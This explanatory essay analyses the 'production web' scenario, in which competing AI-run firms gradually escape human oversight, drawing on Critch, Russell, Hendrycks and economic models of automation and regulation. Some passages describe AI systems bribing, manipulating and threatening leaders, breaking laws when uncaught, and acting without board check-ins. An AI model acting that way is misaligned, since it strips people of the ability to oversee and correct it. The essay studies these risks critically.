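# The production web: could competing AI-run firms escape human control?

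## What the production-web scenario says

The production web is a scenario about how artificial intelligence could harm humanity through ordinary business. Many competing companies hand their management over to AI systems, come to trade mainly with one another, and eventually no longer need people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2021 on the forum LessWrong, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two years later, he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell revised it in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the ways AI could damage whole societies. They write that most research on such dangers has dealt with a single AI system whose goals go wrong. The production web instead involves many firms, none of them in charge, and nobody in the story intends the outcome.

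Writers on AI call such a world multipolar, meaning that many actors equipped with AI hold power and none dominates. In a unipolar world, one AI system, or one company or state that owns it, dominates the rest. Nick Bostrom discusses multipolar scenarios in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines them as those in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

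### The story

Critch describes several versions of the scenario. Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build "management assistants", software that analyzes a firm's cash flows, workflows, messages and staff relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them, and even settle quarrels, so they automate most of their own jobs. The tools spread through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing the chief executive, and firms that hold back fall behind.

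Firms close to full automation fill orders faster, handle more negotiations at once and come up with more inventive deals. A small economy of these firms develops in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. It also includes "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity.

Critch says little here about why these firms would prefer one another as partners. Grey and Segerie (2025) offer an explanation in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter that retells the story. They give the example of a steelmaker whose purchasing software requests iron ore quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Suppliers with human sales teams take hours or days to reply, while a few automated ones reply at once. Delay costs money, so within months the steelmaker buys only from the automated suppliers. Human approval also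 slows decisions inside the firm, and a chief executive who insists on it takes hours over deals that her rivals close in minutes.

Together, the automated firms can now keep producing without input from companies outside the group. Critch calls such a group a production web. One of the firms builds an "engineer assistant" that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

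At this stage people are doing well, with plentiful and very cheap goods and services, which is a large part of why nobody stops the process. Banks run by people cannot keep pace with the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Even the firms' own board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing" humanity. There are also few grounds for an antitrust lawsuit. Antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which is roughly a test of whether a company's conduct leaves its customers worse off, and these customers are getting more for less money.

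People eventually agree that the firms are working towards goals that leave out human survival. By then the firms' facilities are so widespread, well defended and essential to basic needs that nobody can stop them. The firms no longer have to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. They deplete arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive. Critch describes this last stretch in the least detail, in only a few sentences, although the scenario's conclusion depends on it most.

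### Four versions with one ending

Critch then retells the story three more times and changes who does what.

| Version | How automation starts | Money | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, management first | Management assistants; engineering follows | Firms leave the banks for digital currencies | Lose the paper trail, and audits fail |
| 1b, engineering first | Coding assistants; a "manager assistant" follows | As in 1a | As in 1a |
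| 1c, banks adapt | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the firms as customers | Demand regular reports, then compete for the firms by loosening rules |
| 1d, fast | Free bargaining software, released on day 1 | A new digital currency | Move slowly against something that looks beneficial |

In version 1c, governments do try to regulate the firms. They require the firms and their banks to report what they spend and how society will benefit. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow them or lose significance. Grey and Segerie add that AI managers drive this regulatory competition by announcing that they will move to friendlier countries. Some citizens in 1c ask for a shutdown, but their governments find no way to carry one out short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

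Version 1d compresses the whole story into months. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a currency, GasCoin, and gives away bargaining software to get people to use it. Developers use GasCoin to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which exist as programs, find deals on the web and take a cut through self-executing contracts. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They place true but carefully chosen leaks on anonymous news sites. They give away houses, eventually 100,000 a day, and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise push for regulation. At the start of the second year, a DAO brokers the elimination of all nuclear weapons, using visits from armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Factories that build more factories then appear. Each takes about six hours to assemble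 and starts five more every day, so one factory would become about sixty million in ten days if none ran out of material.

Version 1d is a different kind of story from versions 1a to 1c, in which no firm has to plot against anybody. The programs in 1d manipulate, bribe and threaten, so it resembles the familiar story about a scheming AI, but with several schemers. Finding 1d absurd is not in itself a reason to reject 1a.

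All the versions move from less automation to more, from more human control to less, and finally from human existence to extinction. Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, meaning a social process that tends to reach the same end whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front and back can change places and the group still arrives. To keep one person out of the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that one person not to go. Critch suspects the same is true of AI. Correcting or shutting down one system or company would not stop a production web, and might even be harder than changing the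 structure in which they all compete.

The process in the production web is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that brings a system back on course when something disturbs it. Producers that rely on people are slow, so they lose business to faster ones. The result is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or give way to automated rivals. Not every such process is harmful, and Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition among regulators as a process that could protect society.

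Critch sees two compatible ways to explain the disaster, as chemistry and biology both explain the body. One can blame many firms, each of which contributed and none of which was mainly responsible, or one can blame the competition that took control away from people and then drove them extinct. He wants to act on both explanations. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and the second suggests lowering the pressure to produce and finding ways of interacting that reward cooperation.

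The four variations show that Critch can reach his ending from several starting points, but four stories by one author cannot establish that the process is robust. In the comments under the 2021 post, a reader who calls it one of the most important ever written on the subject still objects to an assumption behind almost all the scenarios, that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can push back. If these things happen often enough, the control loop is too weak for the story to work.

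### Where would a closed loop come from?

The idea of an economy that carries on without people predates Critch's post, and he credits the term "ascended economy" to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander set the idea out in 2016 in *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes car batteries. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the final customer is a mother who wants to drive her child to soccer practice. He then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, the chief executive with a program and the shareholders with an automated fund, and has the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. Each replacement is profitable and the economy keeps growing, but it no longer serves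 any human purpose.

Alexander then makes a good argument against himself. If one company turned steel into mining robots and another turned mining robots into steel, they could trade for ever, even if nobody else wanted either product. The difficulty is how such a loop would start, because the first companies had to sell to people, the next had to sell to companies that sold to people, and so on, so every company traces back to some human demand. Since nobody demands a loop, Alexander concludes that one could form only by accident. For instance, there might be a hundred layers between a mining firm and the nearest human customer, with a small mismatch at each layer that adds up. He has a small-scale example of such an accident, in which two pricing programs drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

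In Critch and Russell's account, speed provides the motive that Alexander could not find. Fast institutions drift towards other fast institutions, so a loop can form without any firm intending it, as long as each firm prefers suppliers that respond quickly. This explains how firms choose their suppliers, but it explains much less about who buys the final product. A web could operate without any human workers or suppliers and still depend on human customers.

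McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes exactly that case: no people in manufacturing or management, and an economy that still exists to supply what people buy. He treats each purchase as a kind of vote on what to produce. In his model, production process $k$ runs at a rate $z_k \geq 0$, and per unit of running it uses up $\text{In}_{k,i}$ of commodity $i$ and makes $\text{Out}_{k,i}$ of it. Natural resources add $\text{Endow}_i$. The amount left over for consumers is

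$$x_i = \text{Endow}_i + \sum_k z_k\,(\text{Out}_{k,i} - \text{In}_{k,i}), \qquad x_i \geq 0.$$

The objective is to maximise $\sum_i p_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is the price at which people buy exactly what is on offer. Goods that only firms use have $p_i = 0$. The optimisation instead gives them a "shadow price", which reflects what they add to the things people buy. McAllester follows the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who proved that a plan meets the first-order condition for an optimum exactly when shadow prices exist at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Firms that seek profit at those prices therefore do what a central planner would tell them to do.

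As long as human purchases set the target, a closed loop of Alexander's steel and mining robots is unprofitable in this model. The loop supplies nothing to consumers and so earns nothing from them, but the land and ore it uses up have a positive price whenever someone could have turned them into goods that people want. Some process in the loop must then run at a loss, and an optimal plan would exclude that process.

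People might not go on setting this aim. McAllester asks whether an automated pursuit of it might have "alignment vulnerabilities" as the economy evolves, but leaves the question open. People without wages would have to live on shares, savings or public transfers, and if those ran out, they could no longer influence the aim through their purchases. "Closed loop" should therefore mean that the web doesn't need people as workers, suppliers or customers, which is a stricter condition than full automation.

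### What changed after 2021

Critch and Russell kept the plot but changed many of the details. They dropped the digital currencies and the passage on antitrust law. They label their version "Story 1b", but in it companies automate management first, as in version 1a from 2021. Quality of life now improves in almost every country. Some idealistic companies keep human workers and go under because they cannot match their rivals' prices. Audits fail simply because there are few records that a person can read.

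The ending is also less certain. Humanity has to decide when and how to physically stop the web, and extinction is only one possible outcome. In the best case, people organise a shutdown and then live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight a war against the automated companies or die out before they can defend themselves.

Critch and Russell summarise the story in four steps. First, AI spread while it was still helping its users. Second, control passed gradually from people to AI systems, because institutions competed to work faster internally and to close deals faster, which favoured fully automated partners. Third, people could not agree on when and how far to slow down or stop. Fourth, once the loop had closed, the companies had no incentive, either as producers or as sellers, to protect human well-being, and they eventually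 became harmful.

They also offer precedents. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms together knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though no single firm was to blame. Humans created the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. These examples make diffuse blame, entrenchment and dependence more plausible. However, none of them is a closed loop, and people stepped in after the flash crash and reversed the damage.

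The most consequential change is in what the firms want. It bears on alignment, which Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), defines as getting an AI system to try, or to succeed, to do what a person or institution wants. Single-single alignment is the simplest case, with one system and one owner or user. Critch wrote that post largely because he thought progress on single-single alignment would not be enough in a world of many owners and many systems. He scored research areas by how much they would help humanity survive AI. Preference learning, which teaches a system what its user wants, got 1 out of 10. Accountability in machine learning, which involves many people and many systems, got 8. (So did interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, which he files under single-single. The pattern is not a clean one.)

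The 2021 story does not illustrate his view very well. Its firms loosely aim at "maximizing production", but their real objectives are encoded in opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. A sceptic could fairly answer that the owners simply bought AI systems that did not do what they wanted, and that the same failure happened many times. In the 2023 version, the firms aim for a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. These goals are much closer to what an owner might ask for.

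Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) describes a later version of the scenario that does not require misaligned AI. He calls the process "extinction by industrial dehumanization" and gives it a 50 per cent chance of happening. He expects a machine economy of industries such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight to crowd out a human economy of health care, farming, education and entertainment. The AI systems involved may fully obey their users, some of whom do not mind this outcome. Critch guesses that 1 to 10 per cent of people would knowingly tolerate the change. This version is somewhat less striking than the original because it depends partly on people accepting the result.

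### Three outcomes

The versions differ in how badly things end, and an argument that supports one ending may do nothing for another.

In comfortable powerlessness, people are alive and well supplied but can no longer change the economy's course. Alexander imagines governments and charities giving every citizen a few shares in the ascended economy, which he thinks would be a really good outcome, at least for a while. The middle of Critch's story is much the same. Grey and Segerie still count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could never recover its full potential. They separately discuss the loss of purpose that people might feel once machines do everything better, which could happen even if people kept control.

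In the best case of the 2023 version, switching off the production web causes deprivation, meaning that people survive but go short of food, water or other necessities.

All four versions from 2021 end in extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a somewhat different path to it. In its story of unintended extinction, robots gain legal rights, become the main producers and consumers, and outnumber human voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops, so they replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. The network of firms is less prominent in this story, but the economy still no longer needs human customers and outbids them for land.

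The scenario is a chain of seven claims. If the first six hold, people end up powerless but comfortable. Deprivation or extinction requires the seventh as well, though people could also cause their own deprivation by shutting down the production web.

1. AI systems become able to run companies, and with robots to staff them, faster and more cheaply than people can.
2. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not, until AI systems make most of the decisions in most firms.
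3. AI-run firms come to trade mainly with one another, because they deal faster than firms run by people.
4. The loop closes, and the production web needs people neither as workers nor as suppliers nor as customers.
5. Boards, courts and governments lose the power to object, because they cannot follow what the firms do, cannot prove harm, or fear losing the firms to other countries.
6. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, stopping the web would cost more than they can bear or manage to organise, so it keeps running.
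7. The firms pursue goals that give human needs no weight, and they take or use up the land, water and air that people live on.

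## The case that competition would push people out of running firms

Defenders of the early claims in this chain, about how AI-run firms displace firms run by people, point to four pressures. None of them requires an AI system to deceive anyone or an owner to want to remove people. Under these pressures alone, people would lose control of the economy but would not necessarily face deprivation or extinction.

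### Four pressures on a firm

The most obvious advantage of an AI manager is faster decisions, and this advantage grows as the software improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software takes ten hours to prepare a decision and a board takes another ten to approve it. A rival with no approval step is twice as fast. If the software then becomes a hundred times faster, the rival needs six minutes, while the first firm still needs just over ten hours. The first firm now takes about a hundred times as long as its rival, even though its board works as fast as before.

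Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a feedback loop that makes this worse. When business moves too fast for people to follow, it makes sense to hand more decisions to AI, which speeds business up further. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines how supervision would end inside a single firm. At first people check the AI's work carefully. After months or years without finding anything to correct, the firm drops the checks to save time and gives the AI vaguer tasks. An AI that has spent a year making advertisements from detailed instructions is now told only to produce a new campaign based on past successes. The firm gives it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out such tasks.

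A firm has some reason to stop checking an AI's work after a long run of good results, since those results are evidence that the AI does its job. But they are weak evidence about rare errors, which are the most likely to be disastrous.

Speed also affects who trades with whom. Suppose a deal requires five replies from each side, and people need four hours for a reply while software needs one minute. Two firms run by people finish in 40 hours. If one of them automates, the deal still takes about 20 hours. Two automated firms finish in ten minutes. Automating therefore only halves the time a deal takes while a firm's partners are run by people, but a firm that has already automated can close deals about 120 times faster by switching to automated partners. If a firm's success depends on how many deals it can close in a week, each firm that automates gives the others a stronger reason to do the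 same.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) draws on a similar idea from the economist Brian Arthur. Arthur showed that a product can become the better choice because most people already use it, even if a rival is superior, and that the market can then get locked into it. Hila applies this to individual users who stop checking what AI tells them, and the idea extends fairly easily to firms. But saving time on a contract matters much less when the goods take a long time to deliver. A ship takes weeks to carry iron ore across an ocean, so a steelmaker that saves 20 hours on the contract gains little unless prices move in the meantime.

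Firms that keep people in the loop then have to change or close. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside compare them to a clothing company that still uses manual looms. In Critch and Russell's account, idealistic companies go out of business. Grey and Segerie describe a less dramatic route, in which shareholders revolt because the company's quarterly returns lag behind those of automated competitors. The company keeps its "human in the loop" policy, but the policy becomes a number in a report. This route seems more likely to me for a large company, and it would be harder to see from outside than a bankruptcy.

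Some early signs of this pressure have appeared. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. This is one executive's explanation of his own layoffs, and a company can cut half its staff while people still make all the important decisions.

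The last pressure comes from software that improves the management tools. In Critch's story, an "engineer assistant" keeps upgrading them, so a firm that has just caught up with its rivals soon falls behind again. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside imagine an AI that can do world-class AI research. Someone makes 10,000 copies, each working a hundred times faster than a person, and decades of progress take a few months. That is equivalent to a million researchers, but the calculation assumes that research is limited by the speed of thinking. Experiments also need computers and take time to run, however fast the AI thinks.

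Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, in their model of automation, better software increases the pressure on firms to automate. Each firm expects to win customers by automating more than its rivals, but the rivals do the same, so all of them automate further and nobody's market share changes.

### How a board gives up its check-ins

Critics of Critch's 2021 post asked why an AI chief executive that served its owners would not simply explain the situation to them. Critch responded by working out how these pressures would affect a boardroom.

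In his answer, the AI chief executive does so at first. It pauses regularly to check in with the board, explain its decisions and take correction, which keeps its decisions closer to what the board wants. Then the board notices that these check-ins slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead because it would rather have things done than have them perfect.

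Every other board is doing the same. Each wishes the others would stop, and all would prefer a joint restraint, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to agree on one or enforce it. Critch calls this a bargaining failure. He mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, since it restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.

The AI follows its instructions throughout and the board approves every step, so Critch thinks better obedience would not solve the problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that an AI manager that behaves like this is simply misaligned.

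### The check-in as a game

A game with two firms shows why each board would let AI run its firm despite disliking the idea. The payoffs below are invented, and only their ranking matters for the basic result. Each payoff counts both profit and the board's control over the firm, and higher numbers are better for the board. Firm A's payoff comes first.

| | Firm B keeps check-ins | Firm B drops them |
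|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps check-ins | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A drops them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B keeps its check-ins, Firm A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them, because it then wins business from a slower rival. If Firm B drops its check-ins, Firm A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. Dropping them is better by 1 either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. Firm B faces the same payoffs, so both firms drop their check-ins and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. This situation is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

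Talking does not help in a single round, because each board can promise to keep its check-ins and still gain 1 by breaking the promise. An enforceable agreement solves this by preventing either board from dropping its check-ins alone. The boards then choose between keeping them for 3 each and dropping them for 2 each, so both prefer to keep them.

A large enough fine $F$ for dropping check-ins can achieve the same result without any agreement between the firms. A firm that drops its check-ins gets $4-F$ if its rival keeps them and $2-F$ if its rival drops them too, while a firm that keeps them still gets 3 and 1. Any fine above 1 makes keeping them the better choice in both cases. A fine of 0.5 changes neither firm's choice and leaves both with 1.5. If the authorities catch only one offender in four, the average penalty is a quarter of the stated fine, so the fine has to exceed 4.

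Firms also meet their rivals again and again, and this can sustain cooperation without any outside authority. Suppose each firm keeps its check-ins until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every round after that. Let $\delta$ be the value it puts on a payoff one round later, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Cheating does not pay if

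$$1 \leq \delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Most firms look far enough ahead to satisfy that condition. It becomes stricter if the rival takes time to notice the cheating. If the cheating goes unseen for one extra round, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.71. Cooperation also fails if one round of cheating captures the market for good, because the rival can no longer retaliate.

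There is evidence that repetition helps cooperation. Hila describes tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The most successful strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Hila also cites Elinor Ostrom, who studied how real groups manage shared resources and found that communication and repeated dealings favor people who return cooperation. Both findings count against the view that firms must end up at 2 each. But a player using tit for tat has to see what the other player did, and board check-ins are private.

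The argument depends heavily on the numbers in the table. If unsupervised AI made expensive mistakes, a firm that dropped check-ins while its rival kept them might get 2.5 instead of 4. A board would then keep its check-ins as long as it expected its rival to do the same, so a credible promise from the rival would be enough to persuade it.

The payoffs could also be wrong in the other direction. Boards that cared only about profit might get 3.5 each when both dropped their check-ins. They would not want to stop, and a bargain between them would not help anyone else who was harmed. In Critch's 2021 account, the boards regret what they are doing. His 2024 version is closer to the profit-only case, because some owners don't mind the outcome. The remedy there would have to come from outside the firms.

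### A model with many firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove a similar result for any number of firms. Their model covers layoffs and lost sales and doesn't include boards or a loss of control, but it addresses a natural objection to Critch's story, that firms need customers and customers need wages.

Each of $N$ identical firms chooses what share $\alpha$ of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves $s$, the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of the AI. It also costs the whole sector $\ell$ in lost sales, because the worker who loses the job spends less. The firm that automates bears only its own share of that loss, $\ell/N$, and its rivals bear the rest. Tasks become harder to automate as the firm goes on, at a rate $k$. Each firm therefore stops at

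$$\alpha^{\text{firm}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad \alpha^{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

would give the firms the highest combined profit (when both values lie between 0 and 1).

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms. AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and people who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost income. With the wage and $k$ both set at 1, $s$ is 0.7 and $\ell$ is 0.35. Each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for them collectively. Owners and workers both end up worse off, and every firm can foresee this.

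The remedies perform much as they do in the two-firm game. A tax on profits does not change what a firm decides, because it takes the same fraction of profit either way. A universal basic income makes people better off but leaves the gain from automating one more task unchanged. A tax on each automated task works if it equals the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, which in this example is 30 per cent of a wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that voluntary agreements fail. They derive this from a game in which firms choose once and simultaneously, so it is weak evidence about firms that watch one another for years.

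The model does show that firms' need for human customers only weakly restrains automation. Each firm can gain by laying people off even when it can see that layoffs are destroying its market. In a closed loop, where the firms no longer sell to people and $\ell$ is zero, this restraint disappears. Full automation then doesn't reduce the owners' sales, so they have no commercial reason to want a tax.

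### Why stopping one firm would not be enough

Critch claims that competition works as a control loop. If one firm slows down to consult people, its customers go to faster firms, its profits fall, and its shareholders either replace the managers or sell their shares. The industry's average speed then returns to where it was.

The same reasoning applies if a government closes the firm or corrects its software. The orders go to the next fastest firm, which has just as much reason to cut people out as before. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, rivals' choices affect how much profit a firm earns but not which choice earns it the most, so one firm's restraint doesn't change any other firm's decision. If a government closes one firm out of a hundred, each survivor bears 1/99 of the lost sales from its own layoffs instead of 1/100.

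Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give an example from the AI industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was meant to be free of the need to make money. In 2019 it adopted a capped-profit structure so that it could raise capital and keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which was meant to focus more on safety, but Anthropic also decided that it had to sell products. The companies moved in the same direction although their founders had different intentions, which is the pattern Critch describes. However, the example shows firms giving up restraint about making money, while the people who run them kept their jobs.

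The loop is weaker where there is less competition. In the layoff model, a monopolist bears the whole loss from its decisions and automates no more than is best for it. Critch's post cites policy research which found that firms have sometimes competed to be safer, and that the pressure varies by industry. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, so its customers reward safety as well as speed. The production web therefore seems more likely to start in industries with many similar firms and buyers who care mostly about price and delivery. The materials and construction companies in Critch's story fit that description fairly well.

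### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks makes a similar argument about which AI systems survive, rather than which firms do, and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion.

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions aren't specific to living things, and he argues that AI systems meet all three. Developers build many different systems, they base new ones on old ones and imitate their rivals' successes, and firms buy more of whatever works best.

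The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general form of this idea, shows what selection does to any trait. Let $z_i$ be a trait of system $i$, such as how strictly it obeys the law, and let $w_i$ be the number of successors it leaves. The average of the trait changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}.$$

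The first term is negative if strict systems leave fewer successors than lax ones. The second term covers changes between a system and its successors, such as when a developer retrains the next version to be stricter.

Hendrycks expects the first term to be negative. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it can do so whenever that helps it, so on average it does better. Some less responsible companies will choose it, and others will have to follow or fall behind. He calls the traits that spread in this way "selfish", meaning that they extend the influence of AI systems in ways that harm people. The systems need not intend this, so a scheduling program that puts a thousand people out of work counts as selfish.

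He also expects people to lose control of the second term. Once AI systems design their successors, many generations could pass in minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon have little influence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside add that people would by then have little to offer in return for cooperation, because involving them in a decision would only slow it down. This argument draws on biology, but it arrives at the same preference for fast trading partners as the economic argument.

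The argument is weakest on the sign of the first term, which depends on what buyers and governments reward and so can't be settled by logic alone. Hendrycks lists usefulness to the user as the first trait likely to spread, followed by merely appearing useful. In one of his examples, web browsers evolved quickly because users abandoned the slow and insecure ones, which served people well. In another, the recommendation software on social media evolved to hold people's attention, and he thinks it has done them a lot of harm. The difference seems to be whether users could easily tell that a product was bad for them. Large enough fines would also change the sign if lawbreakers were usually caught.

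Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe two endings. In one, AI provides for everybody, and people lose the skills and knowledge to run things themselves, living comfortably but without power. In the other, from their story "Autonomous Economy", competition continues to favor selfish systems after people have stopped paying attention, and the systems eventually pursue their goals with no regard for human welfare. Selection would give a reason for the firms' goals to get worse over time, which Critch's 2021 story lacks. This argument assumes more than the one about check-ins, because it needs strong selection for harmful traits as well as for speed.

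### What has to be true

The economic case depends on large gains from speed. If a human check-in adds one day to a factory that takes two years to build, the firm loses almost nothing by keeping it, and the payoff of 4 in the two-firm game falls towards 3. A day's delay would matter more in markets where prices change by the minute. The gains from speed must also outweigh the losses from an unsupervised AI's mistakes, which experiments with AI-run businesses have begun to measure.

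People must also be weak bottlenecks, meaning that firms lose little by doing without them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives conditions for this in a model where firms can combine people and machines in any proportion. Production becomes machine-only if machines cost no more than people and outperform every combination that includes people, both at doing work and at coordinating it. Some firms must employ people if some combination that includes them outperforms machines alone and people will work for no more than the machines cost to run. As computing gets cheaper, it becomes harder for people to accept wages that low, because they have living costs.

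The same model suggests that the economy could split into human firms and machine firms even if people stay employed. If people and machines have the same productive skills but people are better at coordinating, firms tend to be entirely human or entirely machine. Mixed firms do best when people and machines coordinate equally well and have complementary skills. If firms did split, a production web could grow alongside a functioning human economy, and nobody in the human firms would be supervising the machine firms.

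People may be worth keeping in charge even if AI makes better predictions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) discusses work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, who show that an organization may do best to leave a decision with a person when that gives the person a reason to gather information the AI lacks. In the paper's own account, whether human experience stays in use depends on the cost of checking AI's work, and check-ins survive if checking is cheap. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a finding by Bastani and Cachon that paying people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable, because an inspector who almost never finds a fault has little reason to look hard.

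Hendrycks doubts that people would remain useful for long. He considers the argument that AI systems would want human colleagues because varied groups make better decisions, and replies that adding toddlers to a jury does not make it more accurate. His comparison depends on AI surpassing people at everything that matters to a firm, including knowing what customers want and what a board would object to, and whether it will do so is in dispute.

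Finally, the argument requires that the firms have no binding agreement. Two rivals that deal with each other repeatedly might both keep their check-ins, but in an industry with hundreds of firms in dozens of countries, more firms could cheat and cheating would be harder to detect. Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement, so a binding rule would realistically have to come from a government. A fine of 1.5 would be enough in the two-firm game, provided that someone could tell a real check-in from a meeting where the board approves decisions it cannot understand.

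## The case that governments, courts and boards would lose the power to object

A government that wants to keep people in charge of firms has to see what the firms do, show that it is harmful and enforce its orders. In the production-web story, regulators ask for reports, board members worry, and some citizens want the firms shut down. Critch and later writers give five reasons why these objections might have no effect. Each reason has a fairly direct answer, but several of the answers work only while the firms still need people.

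### Unreadable records and cheap goods

In the story, auditors find little because nobody can understand the firms' accounts. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a case that would be even harder to audit. An AI company could punish a critic by quietly giving him a worse version of its software, and he would struggle to prove it.

Critch and Russell themselves give the obvious answer, which is that a regulator can demand readable records before it allows a company to sell anything, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with grocery stores and pharmacies. The agency also tests food for contaminants such as lead, which do damage over years in amounts too small for people to notice.

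Regulators can also measure the firms' effects without reading their records. Critch's firms eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and a gauge can show that a reservoir is falling. It can't show which firms are responsible, but a government doesn't need to know that to cap the total amount of water all firms may draw. Unreadable records would therefore slow a determined government but not stop it.

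Antitrust cases fail in the 2021 story because customers are paying less, but low prices are not the only obstacle. Antitrust law mostly targets firms that agree not to compete or that use market power to shut out rivals. In a production web, hundreds of firms may compete hard, each choosing fast suppliers for its own reasons. Even a court with a much broader idea of harm might therefore find no firm liable.

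But the consumer-price test explains only why antitrust suits would fail, and the story depends on nearly every kind of lawsuit failing. A firm that poisons a river can't defend itself by pointing to its low prices, because environmental law and property law apply other tests. Legislators can also change the antitrust test, which has dominated in the United States only since the late 1970s.

### Countries that compete for firms

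Carvalho gives the fullest account of regulatory competition. He expects governments to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection because they want growth and fear falling behind. If a Western government refuses, its companies either lag behind China's or build their data centers in non-democratic countries. Governments also lose tax revenue. A company can keep its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, so little profit appears in the countries where it sells.

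Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if some countries give up the economic gains from AI to keep their people in control, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least control.

Small countries have the strongest reason to start undercutting, and a few of them are enough to put pressure on all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every country taxes profits at 30 per cent and one considers a cut to 20 per cent. The cut raises revenue only if taxable profits rise by more than half. A country with 10 billion dollars of taxable profits would need to attract more than 5 billion extra, which one or two large companies could bring, while a country with 1,000 billion would need more than 500 billion.

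But firms can't always leave. A mine has to be where the ore is, and Critch's production web consists largely of materials, construction, real estate and utilities, which are among the hardest businesses to move. A country with many customers can also regulate everything sold to them, wherever the seller is based, as the European Union does with its rules on personal data.

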